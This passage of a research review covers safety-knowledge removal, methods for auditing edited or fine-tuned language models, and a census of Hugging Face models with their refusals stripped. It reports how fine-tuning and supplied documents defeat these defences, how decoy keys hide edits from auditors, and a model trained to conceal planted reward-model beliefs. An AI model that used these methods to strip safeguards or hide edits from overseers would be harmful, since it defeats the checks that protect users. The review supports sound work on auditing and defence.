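Hossain and colleagues tried seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' scores on a difficult general exam from around 40 per cent to under 10, about the level of guessing, yet the models could still be made to help with harmful requests. Carefully tuned defences did help against a much weaker attack. One lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1. Hossain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, so defences like this may be worth having against accidents.

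### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data

All these defences try to suppress something the model has already learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead filtered the training text so that the model would not learn it. A program first searched every document for about 6,000 terms typical of research on dangerous biology (the figure comes from EleutherAI's plain-language account of the work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*). Any document with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training set, so more than 90 per cent of the text took very little computing to screen. A small language model then classified the rest and discarded what it labelled hazardous. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

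The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the filtering. The stricter version discarded every document the term search had caught, without using the classifier. This removed about 8 per cent of documents in the main training set. The milder version used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP, the biology questions that Gandikota and colleagues had used to test ELM. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP, far more than random guessing would, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that showed the model one answer at a time, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The models' other abilities hardly changed, though EleutherAI mentions a slight drop in general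 knowledge with the stricter filter.

The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of papers the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the material but still did noticeably worse than the ordinary model. The team also tested circuit breaking, a defence added after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen subjects. It failed after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. It also failed after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed material.

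Ten thousand steps is a record, but it would not be expensive to beat. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, which costs roughly $100 at $3 an hour per card. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is no real barrier but suggest that good data may be, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000. However, that sum paid for test questions as well as documents, and once one person has collected suitable documents, others can copy them.

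### Supplying the missing document

Filtering training data keeps facts out of a model, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. Training on billions of words about other subjects had taught them to find answers in a passage, and that skill works whatever the passage is about.

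Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the document.

How much this matters depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could simply read it. A model that lacks expert knowledge but has a search tool might also be worse than an expert model at choosing what to search for, but Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this in large models.

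Supplying erased information in the prompt can get around a safeguard, but it can also restore protective knowledge. If someone had erased a medicine's warnings from a model's weights, a clinic could put the medicine's leaflet in the prompt, and the model would probably pass on the warnings. But the clinic would first have to suspect that something was missing.

### Improvements since *Deep Ignorance*

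The most promising newer methods also work during the original training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a model for biology, arranged training so that text labelled as biology changed only that part, and then set it to zero. In a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, undoing this took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as for strict filtering, compared with 13 million for RMU. Their method works better than filtering when some documents are mislabelled, and nobody can label a web-sized collection perfectly. However, it slowed general learning by about 6 per cent.

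In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text, which again stood in for a hazard. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Model size (millions of parameters) | Filtering documents | Filtering single words | RMU after training | Filtering plus suppression (DETER) |
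|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

*Millions of tokens of fine-tuning needed to catch up with an unfiltered model.*

The advantage over document filtering grows from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, which is encouraging because released models are far larger than any of these. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, which a single graphics card could process in minutes with a model this small. In a longer attack, the suppressed model's results on medical questions also eventually matched those of the model trained with single words filtered out.

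Token counts from different studies are not comparable. Document filtering withstood 300 million tokens of further training in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but only 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model. The studies used different models, subjects and filters, and they also judged differently when filtering had failed. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the wording of medical papers. A model can probably get better at that quickly just by picking up the papers' style.

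Filtering has a mixed record in released models. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers of biological models have also used it. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), further training can restore some of the missing ability, but nobody knows how capable Evo 2 would have been without the filter.

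Only the original developer can apply these methods, because they work during the model's original training. They could also make censorship more durable. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit, observes that a model cannot produce information missing from its training data unless someone adds it later or supplies it in the prompt. A state that controlled a model's original training could therefore keep information about a massacre out of the model, as O'Brien and colleagues did with information about pathogens, and a local modifier would need good source material to add it. Filtering a public dataset may also affect the models of other developers who don't know it was filtered.

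### Ignorance and recognition

A model trained without information about a hazard may also be worse at recognising it. Research on toxic text gives this some support. O'Brien and colleagues describe two studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic text out of the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on the toxic text.

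Rathi and Radford looked for a similar problem in medicine and got a more favourable result. A simple classifier using the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical words from other words almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's. They then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model that had never seen medical words refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. Filtering whole documents worked badly, because the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

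Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. This fits their finding that filtered models struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. Such a model can learn to decline a whole subject but may be unable to sort the dangerous questions within it from the safe ones. For example, if a developer filtered out everything about fraud, the model might refuse to discuss a suspicious bank letter with a user who needed to hear that it was a scam. None of these experiments tested a case like that.

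O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the results differ because filtering affects knowledge and tendencies differently. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove them. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, takes no special knowledge, and a model may need to see bad examples to learn what to avoid. Computer security would be a hard test for this hypothesis, because people who defend networks need to know much of what attackers know. Whether filtering can limit knowledge useful for attack without limiting knowledge useful for defense is an open question, according to Casper and colleagues.

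## Whether auditors can detect and identify an edit

An edit can add a false medical fact to a model without changing its scores on ordinary text, so a routine test may well miss it. An auditor who has the weights has the best chance of finding such an edit, because the change is in the weights themselves. That chance depends on the editing method and on whether the auditor also has the original, unedited model.

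### Recovering an edit from the variant alone

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) restricted themselves to the edited model, without a clean copy or any information about which question the edit targeted. They worked mainly with ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix to a single weight matrix.

Their tracing method, EditScope, uses the edited matrix as the input. The team made hundreds of edits with known planted answers. They put each edited matrix into the model, fed in five meaningless tokens instead of a question, and trained one layer until the model output the planted answer. After training on 600 examples, the model usually produced the planted answer for matrices it had never seen. The team attributes this to ROME making its edits too strong, so the new answer becomes so probable that it stands out even without the question.

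To undo an edit, they used a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of rank-one tables, ordered from largest to smallest:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The singular values σ give the size of each table. ROME's addition is large, so it should be near the front of the sum. The method therefore deletes the first few tables and keeps the rest, without any training.

| Model | Planted answer correctly named | Original answer restored | Planted answer still given after reversal |
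|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

*Results for ROME, with the best number of deleted tables for each model.*

With r-ROME, an improved version of ROME, tracing accuracy ranged from 88.5 per cent on Qwen to 99.7 per cent on GPT2-XL. Edits were harder to reverse in the newer models. In GPT2-XL, the largest table was almost parallel to ROME's edit, and deleting it alone restored 87 per cent of the original answers. In Llama 3, the edit was spread across several tables, so deleting one restored only 5 per cent, and restoring 80 per cent required deleting fifteen. The deletions did no visible harm to Llama 3's results on six standard language tests.

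"Restored" means only that the next token matched the original model's. Some reversals produced a different error. GPT2-XL originally placed National Highway 45 in Georgia, the edit changed its answer to Venezuela, and the reversal changed it to Mexico. In another case, Qwen still credited Nissan with the BMW 5 Series after the reversal.

These results mostly concern one edited fact and a method the auditor already knows. When the modifier used MEMIT, tracing still reached 91 per cent on Qwen but only 66 per cent on Mistral-7B. With AlphaEdit it fell to between 2 and 3 per cent, probably because AlphaEdit doesn't exaggerate the new answer. The team could still reverse AlphaEdit's changes in 64 per cent of cases on Llama 3, but only after deleting more than 2,000 tables. After a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits, the best reversal rates were 47 to 67 per cent, depending on the model. The paper did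 not test fine-tuning or the concept-erasure methods.

EditScope also recovers only the planted answer, such as "Rome", and not the subject of the question, such as the Eiffel Tower. A separate classifier predicted the type of fact, such as a person's profession or a building's location, from 30 options. It was right 27 per cent of the time on Llama 3, compared with under 4 per cent for guessing. An earlier detector, described in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), only checks whether a given fact was edited, so the auditor has to suspect the fact first.

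Deleting the largest tables removes every edit, so a hospital that had updated 50 drug guidelines would lose them along with one planted falsehood. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits and tried to undo 50 of them by shrinking individual entries within the large tables. On Llama 3 edited with ROME, 76 per cent of those 50 facts returned to the original answer and 84 per cent of the others kept their edit. With MEMIT, the figures were 59 and 55 per cent, which is too low for a hospital. The method also requires someone to have already identified the bad edits.

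### Comparing a variant with its parent

In the tracing experiments, all the training examples were edits of the same clean model. An auditor who can make such examples probably has that clean model, and could subtract its weights from those of the model being audited. The difference shows exactly which matrices changed and, for ROME and related methods, can also show which subjects the modifier edited.

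Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, worked out how. Under the ROME formula given earlier, every row of the change ΔW = W′ − W is a multiple of (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where k is the edited subject's key. An auditor can estimate C from ordinary text and multiply the difference by it, which cancels C⁻¹:

ΔW·C = (v − Wk)kᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Every row of ΔW is a multiple of k. If the modifier made N edits at once with MEMIT, each row is a mixture of N keys. The rank of ΔW is then normally N, so the auditor can also count the edits.

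A key is a list of numbers, so the auditor identifies it by running a list of candidate names through the parent, recording the key each one produces, and calculating how much of that key lies in the recovered directions. Scores range from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). In batches of 10 to 100 edits on three models, the highest-scoring names included 93 to 100 per cent of the edited subjects. About 100 samples of ordinary text were enough to estimate C adequately for MEMIT.

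The auditor then looks for the question whose answer was edited. An edit usually makes a model much more certain of one answer, so the auditor tries many candidate questions about each subject and ranks them by the gain in certainty. For 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the right question ranked first in 51 per cent of cases and in the top 20 in 94 per cent. On a second set of facts with more complicated wording, these figures were 33 and 76 per cent.

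This works only if the true subject is on the list of candidates, so it is better for checking a suspicion than for an open search. A modifier can also disguise the edit. Sun and colleagues mixed the keys of unrelated subjects into the update as decoys, without changing its effect on the real ones. The average rank of 100 edited subjects went from 51, nearly the best possible, to 394, while the edits still worked 96 per cent of the time. They also proved that an auditor who looks only at the structure of ΔW cannot tell whether it contains such decoys.

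The team's main concern was privacy. A developer who edits out Alice's phone number and publishes the new weights reveals that Alice was the subject of the edit. Honest developers therefore have a reason to use decoys too, so an auditor can't treat concealment as proof of bad intent.

### Traces of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning makes small changes to many matrices, and no formula links those changes to a subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, instead compared the internal activity of parent and variant. They ran both models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activity over the first five tokens. For a variant trained on cake recipes, the difference pointed towards baking even though the texts were about other things. They translated the difference into related words and also used it as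 a steering vector, which made the variant's answers resemble the training material.

They gave this evidence to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With only five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of them. An agent without the evidence did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. Both agents did worse on details, with largely complete descriptions for 30 per cent of the models when the agent had the evidence and 1 per cent when it did not.

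The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, the model learns to favour cakes in every context. After the researchers mixed the training material with an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent's average grade reached even "broad subject". The mixing sometimes also weakened the planted beliefs, most clearly in a small Llama model. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The method therefore works best against people who edit models carelessly or have nothing to hide. A model trained only on state-scripted news would probably show traces, but one trained on the same news mixed with ordinary text might not.

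*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the scores the two models give to each possible next token. It compares these scores at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary texts and lists the tokens that fine-tuning boosted most often. It beat the activation method at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part training material.

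Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama that other researchers had given 52 odd beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward, then trained to hide them. The method's word list included words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, and one planted belief was that recipes score better with chocolate in them, however inappropriate. Running the method on Spanish text produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. An auditor who used only English texts could have missed that belief. Kocher and colleagues had the list of 52 beliefs when they matched words to them. An auditor without that list who saw "chocolate" would have a good lead but would still have to work out what it meant.

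Contrastive decoding can give auditors fuller answers by exaggerating the difference between the two models' scores as the variant writes. According to *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), it recovered planted facts word for word, including names and numbers.

A change in what a model assumes or favours may be harder to find than a planted fact. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a Gemma model trained to assume its user was a woman. The researchers tried a method based on internal activity and a simpler one in which a language model compared the model's answers before and after the training. Both methods found real differences, such as how clearly the answers were structured, but these were side effects of the training, and neither method found the assumption. For value edits, this result is more worrying than any of the figures on planted facts. The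 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the related difficulty of establishing which features of a variant the fine-tuning produced.

### Finding the parent

All these comparisons require the right parent model, which uploaders often don't name. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, report that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage. But fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a descendant's weights resemble its parent's far more closely than chance would explain.

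*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) bases a statistical test on this resemblance, comparing it with what two independently trained models would show. The test still linked the mathematics model Llemma to Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of Llama 2's original total. Bin Adil and Aamir compared small samples of weights from 15 models with those of eight possible parents. They identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where it was among the eight, with no false alarms. They could also recover the proportions in which merged models had been mixed.

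In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) also distinguished a model's true descendants from models that had only learned to imitate its answers. This distinction matters when two companies dispute whether one copied the other's weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) extends the approach to over 110 pairs of models, including models of different sizes from the same series.

Tracing a model to its parent is the most reliable kind of audit covered here, though the benchmarks are small and the auditor needs the true parent, or a close relative, among the candidates. It also shows only ancestry, so a clinic could learn that its chatbot descends from Llama and still not know whether anyone had edited it to give a different drug dose.

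### When the auditor can only ask questions

Someone auditing a ministry's chatbot may have access only to its chat window, but can still partly test which model it was derived from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes sending the same prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and several unrelated models. If the suspect model's answers match the possible parent's significantly more often than they match any unrelated model's, it was probably derived from that parent.

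Other tests are somewhat less simple but use different evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the record of the parent's training data to identify its descendants. The method worked on most of about 40 variants, but few developers publish that record. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a way to tell which of two related models came first, but it needs the probabilities the models assign to given answers, which a chat window does not show. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect model, but it assumes that the model's provider isn't trying to evade the test.

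Related tests check whether a service runs the open-weight model it advertises, since providers can save money by quietly substituting a smaller or compressed one. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the auditor runs the genuine weights, sends the same prompts to the service, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

The tests have become cheap. The one in *API-TAIL* (2026) can detect a provider that swaps the model for 10 per cent of requests, using a few hundred requests that cost cents. Differences in honest providers' software and settings could set off false alarms, but the test allows for them and kept to its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services checked. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could still cheat by recognising unusual test questions and sending only those to the genuine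 model.

A failed identity test doesn't show what the provider changed, because compression, a hidden instruction and a political edit can all make answers differ from the reference model's. A passed test is weak evidence against a narrow edit. If someone has changed one fact about one drug, the answers to general questions will look the same. If a ministry openly says it runs its own modified version of Qwen, the test can only confirm that the version is modified.

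### How many questions an audit takes

Without the weights, an auditor who suspects a particular change has to keep asking about it. Suppose the change shows in a fraction p of the relevant answers. The chance that n independent questions all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of answers, this gives 298.1, so the auditor must ask 299 questions. That is manageable for one model, but one count of modified models in public repositories, discussed in the next section, came to 3,471, and testing all of them would take about 1.04 million questions.

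| How often the behaviour appears | Questions per variant | Questions for 3,471 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of relevant answers | 29 | about 101,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 1.04 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 10.4 million |

Asking a million questions is feasible, since software can ask them and another AI model can grade the answers, but they cover only one subject. Checking a hundred subjects would take about 104 million questions, and repeating them in ten languages would take more than a billion. If all 3,471 variants had the behaviour, the audit would still miss about 170 of them, because each test has a 5 per cent chance of failing to detect it.

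The calculation is also optimistic in some ways. It assumes that the questions are independent, but 299 rewordings of one question may all succeed or fail together. If the behaviour appears only after a secret trigger phrase, p is effectively zero for an auditor who doesn't know the phrase. The auditor also has to recognise the behaviour on sight, which is easy for a wrong dose but harder for a slightly warmer description of the government, since the parent may occasionally produce one too. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 2,300 questions to each model to distinguish a variant that gives such descriptions in 2 per cent of answers from a parent that gives them in 1 per cent.

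Comparing the weights first can save most of this work. If a list of boosted words contains "chocolate", the auditor can start by testing prompts about recipes. For this reason, Kocher and colleagues recommend their method of comparing weights as one of the first steps in any audit. Auditors can't use this shortcut on variants whose weights outsiders can't see.

### Whether the parent's test results carry over

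The evidence also suggests that auditors can't save effort by testing the parent thoroughly and assuming that its variants are equally safe. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) write that most well-meaning developers are probably unaware of this. They also found that safety scores varied surprisingly even after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so two firms that adapted the same parent in nearly the same way could get different results.

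Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe can depend on the test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on GSM8k, a collection of school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers much less often than the original on one safety benchmark and more often on another, so a deployer could honestly report either result.

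*DataShield* (2026) offers a partial explanation. After harmless fine-tuning, the models' internal activity still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models had become more inclined to comply with both. If asked whether a request is dangerous, such a model might therefore answer correctly and still help with it.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* cites work by Tan and colleagues, who found that prompts designed to break a parent model's safeguards work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models. A known weakness in the parent is therefore a good reason to check its variants for the same weakness, but a clean result is weak evidence about them. General ability does tend to carry over, as the small changes in exam scores in the earlier experiments suggest, but a variant can match its parent on a broad exam and still have lost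 its refusals.

### Logged instructions over a fixed model

An audit is much easier if the deployer leaves the weights alone and records every other change. Akhtyamov (2026) proposes this in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* for AI systems that help banks decide on loans. The bank commits to one version of the model by recording a digest, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if any weight does. The system may then rewrite only its instructions, its use of tools and the way its components fit together. Each proposed change goes into a tamper-evident log with its cause and test result before anyone deploys it, and a supervisor can read the change as an ordinary text edit.

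Akhtyamov tested the procedure in a simulation of a compliance check. The system flags customers with certain warning signs and an ownership stake of at least 25 per cent. The regulator then changes the rule, for example by raising the threshold to 40 per cent. An automatic gate accepts a change to the system only if it significantly reduces errors on stored cases and makes no more than 0.5 per cent of previously correct answers wrong. Over 90 runs, the gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the accepted changes increased errors on cases held back for checking.

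With a simpler check that counted only visible mistakes, the system accepted 309 harmful changes. In 49 of the 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10 per cent of the customers it should have flagged. Analysts in the simulation reviewed every flagged customer but only 5 per cent of the others, so a system that stopped flagging people appeared to improve. A complete log would have recorded each of those changes with a passing test result, so a supervisor reading the log would still have to check whether the test measured the right thing.

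The simulation used fixed rules and random proposals instead of language models, so it tests the gate but not how a real chatbot behaves. Even a perfect log of instructions leaves some behaviour unexplained, because a model can respond to a new instruction in ways the instruction's author didn't foresee.

Akhtyamov argues that weight changes cannot offer the same kind of record because nobody can break them down into named edits. This is about right for fine-tuning but too strong for ROME and MEMIT, where Sun and colleagues recovered most of the names. A modifier who fine-tunes can still publish the training data and the digests of the original and fine-tuned models, which would let an auditor inspect the data and perhaps repeat the training. This would not show the auditor everything the model learned from the data.

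The logged approach suits open-weight models in one respect, because a downloaded file stays the same until someone alters it, and anyone with access to the file can check its digest. The provider of a hosted model can update it while the customer's instructions stay the same, and Akhtyamov concedes that the log doesn't protect against this. People who use a model through a website can't check its digest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) discusses secure hardware that could prove to these users which model is running, though it would slow the model somewhat and would work only if providers adopted it.

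The approach also removes some of the best reasons for using an open model. Instructions can't add much to a model's abilities, so a deployer who needs good answers in a language the parent model handles poorly will still have to change the weights.

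## Counts of modified models in public repositories

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is a census by the AI security company 10a Labs of models on Hugging Face whose trained refusals someone had deliberately removed. It is the source of the 3,471 variants in the audit calculation and the most detailed count available of any one kind of edit.

### The census of models without safeguards

10a Labs searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific uploaders had published. This gave 17,727 candidate models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. 10a Labs then used GPT-5 to sort them and reject the irrelevant ones, about 30 per cent, which left 12,360.

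| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Mergers with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

A repository is roughly one page on the site, so the same weights uploaded by two people count twice. No human checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, and 10a Labs did not measure how many real cases its search missed, so the margin of error is unknown.

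An earlier study shows how much the total depends on the definition. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 17,104 models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms that suggest missing safeguards. For a reliable set of examples, they took 1,825 models that a directory or the uploader had labelled uncensored and confirmed 1,218 by checking the descriptions. They then used machine learning to identify about 11,000 uncensored models, according to 10a Labs.

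Counts based on tags are lower. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method, compared with about 600 in 2024. A tag shows only what the uploader intended to do. In a study by Sokhansanj that 10a Labs cites, uncensored models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests, so the removal of refusals was often incomplete.

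### Growth and use

Removing refusals took some knowledge of a model's inner workings until November 2025, when a program that automated the job was released. Uploaders published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people who had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

The program accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026, or about 180 a month. That leaves more than 150 a month from other methods, also well above 89. Some of those uploaders may have used the program without mentioning it, since 21 per cent of all the originals had no sign of the technique used. Output may also have been growing already, which a 22-month average would not show. Automation probably explains most but not all of the increase.

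10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a model without safeguards. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began months before the automated program came out, and 10a Labs attributes it to the arrival of packaged models that are easy to install.

The company classed 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It called the other 1,232 ambiguous and had no category for harmless ones, although 37 per cent of all the applications were general chatbots and 16 per cent were tools for processing documents. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, an average of seven each, so most of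 them probably have few users. The figure of 411 counts published code and does not measure how many crimes were committed with it.

Such models also have legitimate uses. The head of an AI security company told NPR that they help with security research and catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher said the police might use one to simulate attacks. Nobody knows how common these uses are, because the models run on people's own computers.

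### Why copies outlast the original

A compressed copy is a complete model with its weights stored less precisely, and it still works if the original is deleted. Originals in the census had an average of 2.4 copies each, and one producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies in total. Most people who make copies are not the producers who removed the safeguards, and only 24 per cent of producers also published copies. If Hugging Face bans a producer, the copies stay up under other people's accounts, in several file formats, and often on other sites too.

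Copying is much more concentrated than production. While 61 per cent of producers published only one model, three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies. The largest made 2,905 and takes requests from the public. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds and seems to include modified ones only incidentally. A host would remove far more models by acting against a few such accounts than by pursuing producers.

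One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says other people still have the models, which is likely, but doesn't say how many remain. A case involving image models is better documented. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised an archive before the deletions and moved the models to another host.

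### Enforcement by the host

Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that has only lost its refusals may not be designed for any of those things, so it is debatable whether the policy prohibits it.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, looked at how Hugging Face applies the rule. In July 2026 the company hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. In early October it took down one whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November it still hosted other models by the same uploader, marketed as unrestricted, and models that other uploaders described as built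 for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed that one and left the others.

The company's head of communications previously told Transformer, for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and encouraged people to report what they found. That reply and the October removal suggest the company acts case by case. It has missed some prominent cases. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when given a plain prompt.

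Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering modified models to everyone is different. The developer of the automated program argues that a handful of companies should not decide what is acceptable, and told NPR about plans to keep the program available if hosts ban such models. Stricter enforcement would therefore mainly affect people who download whatever is easy to find, but it may still be worthwhile because they greatly outnumber the people who can modify a model.

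### The share of all modified models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models of all kinds on Hugging Face. The 12,182 models in the census are less than 0.7 per cent of that total. But many of the 1.86 million handle images or sound, so a comparison with language models alone would be fairer.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports about 356,000 models tagged for language tasks in a snapshot from January 2025. That would put the share at 3.4 per cent. The true share is probably lower, because the census ran for another 14 months while the site kept growing. The snapshot may also be incomplete, because its 1,048,575 entries are exactly as many as an Excel sheet can hold below a header row.

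About 3,750 of the repositories in the census descend from Qwen, equal to about 2.5 per cent of the more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face had counted by August 2026. Unless 10a Labs missed a great many models without safeguards, such models make up at most a few per cent of language-model variants.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models, which had a total of 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, and Chinese models together reached 70 per cent. In the 10a Labs census, the Chinese share of new repositories has stayed between 43 and 51 per cent since mid-2025. The two studies treat compressed copies differently, but people who remove safeguards seem to work on whichever models are popular, and the comparison gives no reason to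 think they favour Chinese ones.

Qwen's dominance may also limit fragmentation. If more than two-thirds of new variants come from the Qwen family, they may differ in many ways but still share whatever slant or gaps Alibaba's original training left.

Repackaging is also an ordinary service. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that three organisations that mainly convert other people's models into convenient formats accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of recent models. One of them, a community that converts models for Apple computers, is also the fourth-largest source of copies in the 10a Labs census. A general ban on repackaging would affect many people who have no interest in removing safeguards.

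### Downloads and tags as measures

10a Labs counted repositories rather than downloads, so models without safeguards could have a much larger or smaller share of use than of uploads. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025 and found that 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6 per cent of the downloads, so more than half the models on the site have hardly any users.

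Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use. The public figures include every request for a model's files, even those from automatic software tests. Longpre and colleagues mention a testing program that keeps fetching a small, outdated model that almost nobody uses. To limit overcounting, they counted at most one download per user per day, and for some analyses they ignored downloads of models more than a year old. Undercounting is harder to correct, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it.

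The choice of measure can change which model comes first. Qwen leads easily on downloads, but in January 2026 DeepSeek had the largest share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Lambert and Brand find that the measures mostly agree on broad trends, such as the growth of Chinese models. The measures provide very little information about a single variant with a few hundred downloads.

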